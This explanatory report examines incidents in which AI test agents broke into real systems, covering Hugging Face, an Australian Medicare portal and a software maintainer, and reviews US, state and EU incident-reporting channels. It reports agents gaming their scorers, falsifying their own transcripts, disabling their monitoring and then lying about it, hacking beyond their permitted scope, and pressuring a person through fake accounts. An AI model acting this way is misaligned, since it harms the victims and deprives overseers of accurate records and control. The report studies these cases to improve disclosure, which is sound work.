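OpenAI conceded that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response". It estimates that the software it now uses to read agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for, and it had misjudged an alert it received on 27 June.

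Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) noted that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI in the same week as the technical report. A subpoena gives a company a reason to publish less, but OpenAI still gave dates for the warnings it missed. Without those dates, outsiders would probably have taken 19 July as the first sign.

### What METR's investigators added

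OpenAI invited two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. METR evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research works on AI safety. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and examined more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' main message board, along with about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning.

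METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. Many of the agents had been given tasks that could not be solved as intended. They looked for ways to fool the program that scored them, divided the work and attacked Hugging Face to find clues about how the scoring worked.

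In its first account, OpenAI (2026) described models trying to get the test's solutions from Hugging Face's database. METR later concluded that the agents seemed to be looking more for how the scorer worked than for the answers. A company that stores no test answers could therefore still attract agents like these if it hosts scoring software.

METR also found that agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts. In roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, an agent had made some recorded commands differ from the ones it ran. All the falsification METR saw was small in scale, but it is a good reason to check a developer's records against the victim's logs, which the agent has less chance to alter.

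The investigation did not cover how OpenAI had investigated the attack or what it planned to fix, so it offers no independent check on OpenAI's account of who knew what and when. OpenAI supplied the data and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR said that, apart from marked cuts, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. The three investigators had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

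METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators knew that a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and they wrote that this affected some of their editing decisions. OpenAI did ask them back twice, the second time to give them a more complete set of transcripts after they had pointed out gaps.

In late July, about a month before its report came out, METR called for companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's findings, according to The Decoder. An investigator invited by the company can explain an attack well, but would also need the company's internal messages and the victims' accounts to establish whether it warned people promptly.

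### The Medicare portal

An OpenAI agent was researching medical spending on 19 June when it tried, and failed, to get non-public data from a national health institute in Australia. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported that the agent had accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

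OpenAI discovered the break-in only because the Hugging Face attack led it to review billions of earlier training and test runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces what happened next using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament in November. OpenAI's security team had documented the case by 12 August. It wrote to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September.

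The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public and described a "security vulnerability". Staff checked the inbox once a day and first saw the message on a Friday afternoon, almost 36 hours after it arrived. They began to test the claim on Monday and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday, 15 September. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which summarises reporting by the Guardian and others, adds that the agency told the Australian Signals Directorate that same day. The agency did not ask OpenAI for details until 22 September, although OpenAI had offered a briefing in its first email.

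The prime minister's office, the national cyber security coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived. Government staff worried that OpenAI would announce it before they were ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September during a visit to the United Nations. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems might also have been affected.

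Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). OpenAI said it had waited because it wanted to finish its investigation and give agencies a detailed account, but it accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

Early accounts are often wrong, which is a reason to wait before sharing them. A week after its first statement on Hugging Face, OpenAI had to clarify that the "pre-release" model it had mentioned was never meant for release, and METR later revised the account of the motive. But neither correction would have changed what Hugging Face needed to do on the first day. The five-paragraph email to Services Australia named the page concerned and explained in general terms what the agent had been able to do, which was enough for the agency to find the flaw within days. OpenAI probably knew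 most of this information by 12 August.

The choice of inbox caused a smaller delay. OpenAI used the well-established process for reporting a flaw in someone else's software, so its message to Services Australia looked like one more tip about a possible weakness, even though somebody had already exploited it. A call to the Signals Directorate that began by reporting an intrusion would probably have got a faster response.

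### Anthropic's disclosures and the British test

Anthropic made its first disclosure on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's. By 9 September it had described four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) says the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had recklessly discounted signs that the targets were real, but found no attempt to hide what they did.

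In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. A developer cannot notify the victims directly in such a case because it does not know who downloaded the package. The repository's operator can remove the package and may be able to identify the users who installed it, so the developer needs to tell the operator first and within hours. Without the dates of Anthropic's notices, it is impossible to judge whether Anthropic did so.

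After OpenAI's announcement, Meta confirmed a similar break-in in August, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, and Google did so in September, according to The Indian Express. The timing suggests that the announcement prompted other developers to search their own records. If so, it did more to uncover these cases than the private exchange among the same companies had done. Some of them may instead have already been investigating and chosen that moment to speak.

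The same problem occurred in government testing. In July the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models for the British government, ran Claude Mythos 5 with internet access and without its usual safeguards against hacking. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute said no harm resulted. By 6 August, as Muncaster noted, it had reported that models from both Anthropic and OpenAI had carried out "sustained, potentially harmful activity" against real people and organisations. The first public account came at most about five weeks after the test.

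The institute returned to the case in October with *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. It replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not lower the rate of attacks, even though the model often answered, when asked separately, that such an attack would be harmful. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs mentioned more often that they were being tested, so their better behaviour may not carry over fully to real work.

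Other developers can turn replays like these into tests of their own models. But replays take time, and the maintainer needed to know immediately, not in October, which code and accounts came from the test.

The visa case is the least documented. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications and that the White House's AI task force made this its first case. That week, the task force's leaders warned developers that they would not tolerate "delayed notification". It is unclear when the model submitted the applications, who noticed and how long Anthropic took to report them.

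A visa office would find such a case especially hard to detect, because an agent that fills in a form does not need to exploit any flaw and its application may look like thousands of others. To withdraw the applications, the office would need their numbers from Anthropic. A description of the model's behaviour would be of little use without them.

### OpenAI's published cases

OpenAI has also published a series of cases in which its agents misbehaved. By 16 October the series had 19 cases, most of them from May or June and so already several months old, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (October 2026). OpenAI chose the cases itself, and readers cannot tell how many it left out or how many runs it searched to find them. Still, such a series can include near misses as well as break-ins.

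On 20 October OpenAI added two more recent cases. In both, agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the software that monitored them, and one then falsely denied it, ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. OpenAI admitted that it had no satisfying explanation, but other companies could still act on the news by checking whether their own agents were able to change their monitoring. Disclosing the cases without an explanation was a considerable change from August, when OpenAI held back the Medicare findings until it could give a full account.

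### Where the time went

Dividing each delay into stages gives a clearer picture than the total:

| Interval | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in to the developer's discovery | 9 days | Up to 54 days |
| Developer's discovery to notice to the victim | Same day | At least 29 days |
| Victim's first contact with a security agency or the police | Within 5 days of the break-in | 5 days after OpenAI's email |
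| Break-in to first public disclosure | 5 days | 97 days |

Press reports say OpenAI took 84 days to tell Australia, counting from the American date of 18 June. The delay was 83 days in Australian time. Late discovery accounts for up to 54 of those days, or about two-thirds.

The delays were shorter for Hugging Face largely because it detected the attack itself. By the time OpenAI understood its own part in the attack, Hugging Face had already contained the break-in, told the authorities and published a notice. OpenAI had little reason to wait, and Hugging Face's staff were ready to answer. Services Australia had apparently noticed nothing and depended entirely on OpenAI to tell it, so it needed the notice more than Hugging Face did, but it was told more slowly. Two cases are too few to establish a general pattern.

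A reporting deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident would have shortened only part of the delay. The draft rules of SAFE, the proposed exchange for AI incidents, would have required a first report within four business days, so an incident discovered on 12 August would have been due for reporting by 18 August. Australia could then have learned of the break-in about three weeks sooner, but still two months after it happened. To shorten the rest of the delay, a developer has to search its agents' records routinely, not only after another incident has embarrassed it.

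### What others could have used sooner

The Medicare flaw is the clearest example. Services Australia confirmed in mid-September that the flaw existed, so it had probably been open since June, and any criminal who found it could also have used it. For at least 29 days, OpenAI had information that would have let the agency fix the flaw without any explanation of the agent's behaviour.

OpenAI's later investigation found that on 26 May, during unrelated research, agents had used six Hugging Face access tokens whose owners had accidentally exposed them online. In July, other agents found 14 more tokens in a public data set on Hugging Face's site. If OpenAI had noticed the May activity and reported it, Hugging Face could have cancelled the six tokens and searched its site for others. That would have made the July attack harder to start, though it might not have stopped it.

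The agents also reached systems belonging to other companies' customers. On 28 July OpenAI said that it had linked four accounts on four services to the attack, and a few more to other tests, and that it would continue to notify the services' owners. The people who had leaked the credentials for those accounts needed only a short message telling them to change their passwords.

OpenAI handled the flaws in Artifactory better, probably because security teams have reported flaws to software makers for decades. It reported the first one to JFrog within a day of finding the compromised server, and it had reported the flaw behind the July escape by the time it went public on 21 July. Many companies run Artifactory, so a fix could protect people with no connection to OpenAI.

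Other defenders had to wait longer for a useful description of the attack. On 24 July, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quoted Helen Toner of Georgetown University, who wanted far more detail so that others could learn from the case. Hugging Face published a detailed timeline three days later. Elastic, a security software company, then matched each stage of the attack to detection rules that its customers could switch on. Elastic concluded that most of the behaviour was familiar and that existing rules already covered it. The company has an interest in that conclusion, but the conclusion agrees with CISA's judgement of the tools that criminals use.

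In late May, OpenAI's staff saw isolated agents communicating and getting onto the internet. A warning at that point could have helped rival developers, since nobody outside the company had yet suffered a serious break-in and an engineer elsewhere could have checked a test network for the same weakness in an afternoon. The largest developers already had a channel for sharing such warnings under the Frontier Model Forum's confidential agreement. It is not publicly known whether OpenAI used it before July. The dates of Anthropic's break-ins are unclear, so it is also unclear whether a warning would have reached Anthropic in time.

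## The channels the US government planned and built, July 2025 to November 2026

In late May 2026, OpenAI's staff saw test agents getting onto the internet without permission, but no US agency then ran a channel meant for that kind of warning. CISA's January 2025 playbook dealt mainly with attacks on AI systems. The Trump administration announced several new channels between July 2025 and November 2026, but only Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws, had publicly begun to take reports.

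| Channel | Lead | Members | What goes in | What comes out | State at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-ISAC | Department of Homeland Security | AI companies; infrastructure operators | Threats that AI companies see | Alerts to companies and operators | Planned since July 2025 |
| Gold Eagle | Treasury | AI developers, software makers, infrastructure operators | Software flaws found with AI | Checked and ranked flaws; patches | Taking in reports since July 2026 |
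| Early access to models | NSA decides which models qualify | Developers that volunteer | Unreleased models | Classified assessments of what they can do | Ordered in June 2026; details not public |
| White House accord | The companies themselves | Six AI companies | Lessons for common standards | Standards and best practices | Signed in September 2026 |
| Early-warning system | Super Intelligence Force | AI developers | Breaches, hacks, jailbreaks | Not announced | Planned since October 2026 |

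### The AI-ISAC

The oldest of these plans is for an ISAC for AI. In July 2025 the administration's AI Action Plan called on the Department of Homeland Security to create one, together with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which evaluates models. Other ISACs each serve an industry, such as banking or health care, so this would be the first to serve a technology. According to Cybersecurity Dive, AI companies would probably use it to share threat information and brief the government. Agencies could then quickly warn businesses about, for example, autonomous malware or a flaw in an AI model. In the invented hospital case, developer A could have sent its list of forty targets to the AI-ISAC, which could have passed it to the health industry's centre within hours.

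In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) want the centre to carry intelligence both ways between developers and national security agencies. They worry that someone will secretly alter a model, for instance by planting text that a developer will collect as training data. They cite Anthropic research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in models of very different sizes. A developer that found such documents might not be able to tell whether a prankster or a foreign intelligence service had planted them. An agency that had seen the same service do this elsewhere could identify it and suggest what else to look for.

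In February 2026 the plan for the centre was still a draft. Nick Andersen, then CISA's senior official for cybersecurity, called it a "pre-decisional memo" with several options, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. He had no launch date. CyberScoop's *What’s next for DHS’s forthcoming replacement critical infrastructure protection panel* reported that he wanted to avoid a government body that ran alongside the industry's efforts without working with them. He also did not want companies to feel that they had to set up a separate group later. Six months after he spoke, the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed SAFE, which looks a lot like the separate group he had hoped companies wouldn't need.

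The AI-ISAC does not appear to have opened since. Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) counted seven of the plan's 103 recommendations as complete on 27 August and could not verify 33 others from public information. Its review of the main achievements does not mention the AI-ISAC.

The delay matters less if existing centres can do the work. The IT-ISAC, which serves the information technology industry, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that they can. It points out that attackers also use phishing and custom malware, and that neither has its own ISAC. An ISAC looks at all the threats its members face and tells them which to deal with first, whereas a centre for one tool would see only some of those threats. If the government has intelligence about AI-driven attacks, it can already share it through procedures that ISACs and agencies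 trust.

That last point is hard to answer, because a new organisation would not by itself give officials more to say. The IT-ISAC has an interest in not gaining a rival, but Michael Daniel of the Cyber Threat Alliance was also unsure how much of the AI threat was new. He told CyberScoop for *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* that phishing with AI tools might prove no different from ordinary phishing, but that AI might also change the threat in ways that called for new methods.

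There is a good case for using existing centres to share intelligence on misuse. A hospital needs the attackers' network addresses and a description of the flaw whether or not they used an agent, and staff at the health industry's centre already know whom to call. The case is weaker for prompt injection and for agents that break into systems without being told to, because the most useful evidence is in developers' records, and a centre for hospitals or water companies has no special right to see them.

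Existing centres have started to work with AI companies, but mostly on using AI for defence. On 3 September 2026 the Center for Internet Security (2026), which runs the ISAC for state and local governments, announced a pilot in which some of those governments use OpenAI's technology to find and rank their security weaknesses. Guidance and lessons from the pilot will be published, but OpenAI did not promise to send the ISAC what it learns about attackers. The National Council of ISACs was considering a working group on using AI responsibly across industries, according to Health-ISAC's *ISACs confront AI’s promise and peril for threat intelligence-sharing*.

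### Executive Order 14409 and Gold Eagle

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. AI companies and infrastructure operators could join voluntarily. The clearinghouse was to coordinate who scans which software, find and check flaws, decide which to fix first, and help distribute the patches. The section on the clearinghouse does not mention attackers or incidents.

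A separate part of the order told agencies to develop a classified way of measuring how well a model can hack, and gave the NSA's director the authority to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers could voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could help choose those partners. In return, agencies would share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". The order states that it gives no power to require a licence. These assessments could show a developer what its model might do if misused, but would not identify anyone trying to misuse it.

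The clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, opened on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. The White House (2026) announced that it had "already begun to intake and prioritize" flaws. *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, described it as a coordination group in which leading AI developers and providers of essential services tell one another about flaws in their software. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, said that its members included developers of open-source AI models but did not name them. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that Anthropic was also likely to take part, and that the administration had not said which agency would manage the daily work or how it would protect sensitive data.

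Such a body is needed because AI now finds so many flaws. In 2021, CISA and others took months to deal with a single flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool used in much commercial software. Suppose ten companies point the same AI model at one free software library and each finds the same 30 flaws. The volunteers who maintain the library get 300 reports and have to work out that 270 are repeats.

Gold Eagle is supposed to remove duplicate reports before they reach the maintainers. Reports arrive through VINCE, a platform run by Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute that CISA already used to coordinate the disclosure of flaws. Software checks whether each flaw is real and new, ranks it, and passes it to analysts at the institute's CERT Coordination Center, who can contact the maker of the flawed software. Engineers from government and industry help fix the most urgent flaws.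 At launch, the administration was still building a way to send details to everyone affected without leaks, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*.

Outside experts were doubtful. In *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Katie Moussouris of Luta Security told Cybersecurity Dive that the coordination center did not have the money for enough analysts. If, for example, 100 reports arrived each day and the analysts could clear 60, the queue would reach 1,200 after a month, and a new report would wait 20 days. Automation could close such a gap, but it is unclear how far it has, because the government does not seem to have published figures for reports received or flaws fixed. Moussouris wanted the government to set a baseline at the start so that outsiders could judge the results.

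Most people who find a flaw will also keep telling the software's maker first. Dan Lorenc of the security company Chainguard expected researchers to turn to the clearinghouse only when they knew a flaw needed national coordination. Several private projects have similar aims, including one run by Chainguard, one by IBM with Red Hat and one by the Linux Foundation. Lorenc still thought the government could provide a valuable service by telling people about a flaw along with what to do about it. Small operators would gain most, since a rural water company, for example, is unlikely to follow the private projects.

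Legal risk may also discourage companies from reporting flaws. Shane Barney, a former security chief at a federal agency, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that there was little detail on how the government would protect companies that did so, especially when the flaws had no fix yet. Most of the existing protection comes from the 2015 Act, and a White House official said at the launch that without it the effort would be "fundamentally challenged". *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, suggests that contracts with participants could replace some of that protection if the Act lapsed.

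### Why a list of flaws is not intelligence about attackers

A vulnerability clearinghouse deals with weaknesses that anyone might exploit, while threat intelligence deals with the people or agents exploiting them. The hospital case needs both. The thieves' program looked for one known flaw in file-transfer servers. If a clearinghouse had prioritized that flaw and hospitals had installed the patch, the program would have failed everywhere without anyone needing to know about the thieves.

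But a patch does not remove an intruder who is already inside. The two hospitals the thieves had entered needed to know about the attack, and the 28 still on the list needed a warning that they were targets. Developer A's records contained this information, but a report of the flaw would have left it out. A patch also would not have helped if the thieves had used stolen passwords, as many of the attackers in Anthropic's 2026 report did.

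Different kinds of threat information are useful at different times. In March 2026 Google's security company Mandiant reported that patches came an average of seven days after attackers had begun to exploit a flaw. During that week a defender can only switch the software off, restrict access to it or watch for known attackers. The attackers' addresses are less useful to defenders who have installed the patch.

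The rules on secrecy also differ. A company wants very few people to know about a flaw before the fix is ready, whereas a hostile address is most useful when every possible victim has it. A breach of a central store of unpatched flaws would therefore be unusually dangerous. Moussouris called such a store a "juicy target" for attackers who would otherwise have to break into more than a thousand software projects one by one.

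Gold Eagle still needs some threat intelligence to do its own job, because the best reason to fix one flaw before another is that attackers are already using it. Intelligence agencies often know which industries a hostile state or criminal gang is targeting. They could help rank the flaws without revealing how they know, since a high ranking reveals much less than an attacker's name.

The separation causes trouble when a developer's own agent exploits a flaw. Gold Eagle takes reports of flaws, but *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* explains that a company with an active incident is supposed to report it through the existing channels. The break-in at the Australian Medicare portal involved both a flaw and an incident, but OpenAI reported it as a vulnerability. An American developer could easily make the same mistake with Gold Eagle, because a flaw is simpler and less embarrassing to report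 than an incident. Gold Eagle would catch most such cases if its form had a field for whether anyone had already exploited the flaw, and every report marked "yes" went straight to CISA's incident staff.

### Getting classified warnings to developers

Gold Eagle also leaves out much of what intelligence agencies know about hostile groups. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, argues for an AI threat fusion center, where government and company analysts would combine what they know. She starts from the government's forced withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June, which she calls a "pickup game" because the two sides had no agreed facts and made up the rules as they went.

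Hersman expects cyber attacks to be an easier problem than biological misuse. Cyber attacks are common, their path from capability to harm is fairly clear, and organisations already exist to share unclassified information about them. Known cases of biological misuse are rare, so developers have few examples to learn from, and information about who is seeking dangerous capabilities is highly classified. She found no established way for government and AI companies to exchange that information. Similarly, the Wilson Center's audit found no public sign of a mechanism for companies that make synthetic DNA to share information about suspicious customers, which the Action Plan had called for.

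Several research organisations have similar ideas. Hersman cites the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which wants a "federal fusion point for AI risk information", and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which wants agencies to share national security intelligence with developers. CNAS (2025), another Washington research organisation, had already judged the existing arrangements insufficient because a handful of companies have most of the technical expertise and the government is trying to catch up.

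Agencies have two ordinary ways to share secret information with a company. They can give a few employees security clearances and show them the material in a secure room, but those employees may be unable to tell the engineers who build the company's classifiers what to look for. Agencies can also write an unclassified version that leaves out where the information came from. Engineers can use that version freely, but it may be too vague to act on.

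Each detail an agency shares to help a developer identify the right accounts also puts the agency's source at more risk. Suppose an agency intercepts a message in which an extortion gang says where it buys its AI accounts. The agency gives developer A only the reseller's name, and A finds 60 accounts, 55 of which belong to honest customers. To identify the other five, A needs another detail, such as the day the gang paid. But few people knew that day, so if A bans exactly those five accounts, the gang may guess that someone is reading its messages.

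A fusion center could make that trade-off easier, because cleared analysts from both sides could work on a case together. The agency's analyst might ask whether any of the 60 accounts had shown interest in hospitals, and A's analyst could find the five without learning about the payment. A could then wait to ban one of them until it broke A's ordinary rules. Another hospital may be harmed in the meantime, so someone at the center would need the authority to decide when the victims' safety matters more than protecting the source.

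The same arrangement carries a risk for developers. Anthropic described the trigger for the June withdrawal as a narrow jailbreak. A developer that reports its next jailbreak to a government center may reasonably fear that the report will become grounds for another order. Hersman accepts that trust is low but sees that as the reason to build routine contacts before the next crisis. That seems right, though regular meetings are unlikely to reassure developers unless the government also limits how it may use their reports. The need for a new building is less obvious. The IT-ISAC says procedures for sharing sensitive intelligence with ISACs already exist, so agencies could first try sharing classified warnings with a few developers through an ISAC.

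### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI. The accord calls for four layers of control at each company, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). First, the company should monitor what its models can do and make sure they do not hack into systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team should check that this monitoring works. Third, an outside auditor should check it independently. Fourth, a committee of the board should receive the reports and see that the company fixes the problems.

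These layers could help with the kind of failure OpenAI had that summer, when different teams had different warning signs and nobody put them together. A board committee that meets a few times a year would be too slow to stop a test, but an internal team with access to every alert might be fast enough. The accord does less for outsiders. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, but none of the four layers involves telling a victim, a rival or an agency about a break-in. The accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

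On 4 October Trump announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, to "coordinate the federal government's engagement" with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that Clayton may let the industry set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards. American stockbrokers have long had such a body, which writes rules for its members and can punish them under a government regulator's supervision. An AI version could make prompt reporting a condition of membership, which would give it more force than the accord.

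The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. This started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. Members agreed to ask the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including "model control and accountability", but did not discuss new laws or rules, Stan reported. They also set up three subcommittees, including one on incident reporting and response.

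In the same week the leaders warned developers about "delayed notification", inadequate repairs and "a failure to take responsibility". They did not say how many days would count as a delay, so a developer in OpenAI's position could argue that it took 29 or more days to tell Australia because a careful investigation required that long. The leaders also announced no penalty, so for now the warning's effect depends on how much companies fear displeasing the White House, which may be quite a lot after the June withdrawal.

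Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of the task force's vice chairs, is to build the early-warning system. Developers would use it to tell the government about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. It is the first planned federal channel clearly meant to cover developers' own incidents, and it could have carried OpenAI's warning signs from May and June. Its usefulness will depend on details the task force has not announced, such as whether developers could report near misses or only confirmed break-ins, and whether the government would pass warnings to the victim and rival developers or keep them to itself. If OpenAI had reported what it knew about the Medicare portal only through such a system, Services Australia would have found out only if an American official had passed the message on.

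The task force met again on 12 November. Members discussed both how banks, energy companies and emergency services report attacks and national standards for how developers report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. Michael described progress on the standards, but the task force adopted nothing, according to an EconoTimes article relaying a Reuters report.

In its latest known step, soon afterwards, the task force urged federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of AI companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. The October warning already discouraged late reporting, and this step gives developers a reason to report early. But it is only a request to agencies, and it would not stop a victim or a state from suing.

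Criminal enforcement may also discourage developers from sharing. Executive Order 14409 directed the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. In early November the Justice Department launched a unit with a similar name, the Super Intelligence Task Force, to keep the technology from being "manipulated by bad actors at home or abroad" (Bonk, 2026, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*). The obvious targets are criminals who misuse agents, but a developer whose own agent has broken into a computer system will still want to know whether prosecutors will see its report before it files one.

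### CISA's place in the new arrangements

The day after the announcement, Geller reported that CISA had no visible part in the Super Intelligence Force. CISA has spent years building contacts with the power companies, hospitals and water utilities that need the warnings. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding security company Corridor, objected to Treasury leading Gold Eagle. He said Congress had given CISA the job of warning people about flaws, and that the administration should restaff the agency and repair its partnerships instead of building a replacement.

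The administration has some reasons for its choices. Large banks, which Treasury knows well, were among the first companies to use Anthropic's Mythos model to look for flaws. The intelligence and defence officials who lead the task force are better placed than CISA to get secrets released to developers. CISA has also lost many of its staff. It does, however, help to run Gold Eagle, whose reports arrive through a platform CISA already used.

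Its absence from the task force could still cause two practical problems, one of them legal. The 2015 Act normally protects developers from lawsuits only if they report through the Department of Homeland Security, so a developer that first reports to a system inside Michael's department may be less protected than one that emails CISA.

The other problem is getting the warning to the people who need it. Developer A's list of forty hospitals is not a software flaw, so it does not belong in Gold Eagle, and the AI-ISAC does not exist. The early-warning system might accept the list, but a defence official who received it on a Saturday would need someone who knew whom to call at each hospital. Routing reports through CISA, with copies to the task force, would ease both problems if CISA had enough staff to answer on a weekend.

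## Mandatory reports and exchange between countries, 2025 to 2026

The US government's own channels have so far been voluntary, but California, New York and the European Union have laws that require AI developers to report some incidents. Lawmakers finalized all three before the break-ins of summer 2026 became public. The laws differ most in whether such a break-in counts as an incident.

### What each law counts as an incident

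California's SB 53 covers "frontier models", meaning models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's trained parameters, changes them or steals them, and death or injury results.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and death or injury results.
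- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to bring out such deception do not count.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The law lists cyber attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight as one possible cause. An unprompted break-in by a model could therefore count, but only if its harm reached one of these thresholds.

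New York's RAISE Act covers the same four kinds of incident (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*). The final version, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026, brought key definitions closer to California's (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* lists the harms that make an incident serious under the Act: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The list does not include hacking, but the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) sets a deadline for reporting any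 "serious cybersecurity breach", including cyber attacks.

The code is voluntary, but the Commission accepts it as a way to comply with the Act, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. A company that has not signed the code could argue that a break-in with no lasting damage is not a serious incident.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, AI Act and code |
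|---|---|---|---|
| Incident | The four kinds above | The same four kinds | The Act's serious harms; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
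| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority, such as the police, if life is in danger | An office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority if life is in danger | The Commission's AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |
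| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duty since 2 August 2025; Commission's enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |

In both states the duty covers every developer of a frontier model, but only those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue face these penalties. The EU's fines could be far larger, up to €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. The Commission can also demand documents, access a model to test it and order corrective measures, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

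When each deadline starts matters as much as how long it is. In California, a developer might argue that it had not "discovered" an incident until it finished investigating. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) leaves less room for this argument, because the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Under the EU code, the period starts when the company becomes aware that its model was involved.

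### One break-in under three laws

Suppose that a developer sells its models in the EU and both states and has signed the code. During a hacking test, one of its agents gets onto the internet and copies 80,000 appointment records from a hospital group in France. The developer learns of this on 1 March 2027, when all three laws are in force. The reports it owes depend on what else happened:

| Version of the case | California | New York | EU code |
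|---|---|---|---|
| The agent only copied records | None | None | 6 March |
| It also falsified its own log to hide this from the developer | 16 March, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | 4 March, on the same condition | 6 March |
| It also disabled hospital systems, and a patient died | 16 March | 4 March | 3 March if the disruption is serious and irreversible; otherwise 6 March for the breach and 11 March for the death |

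If other patients were still in danger, both states would also require the developer to tell a suitable authority by 2 March.

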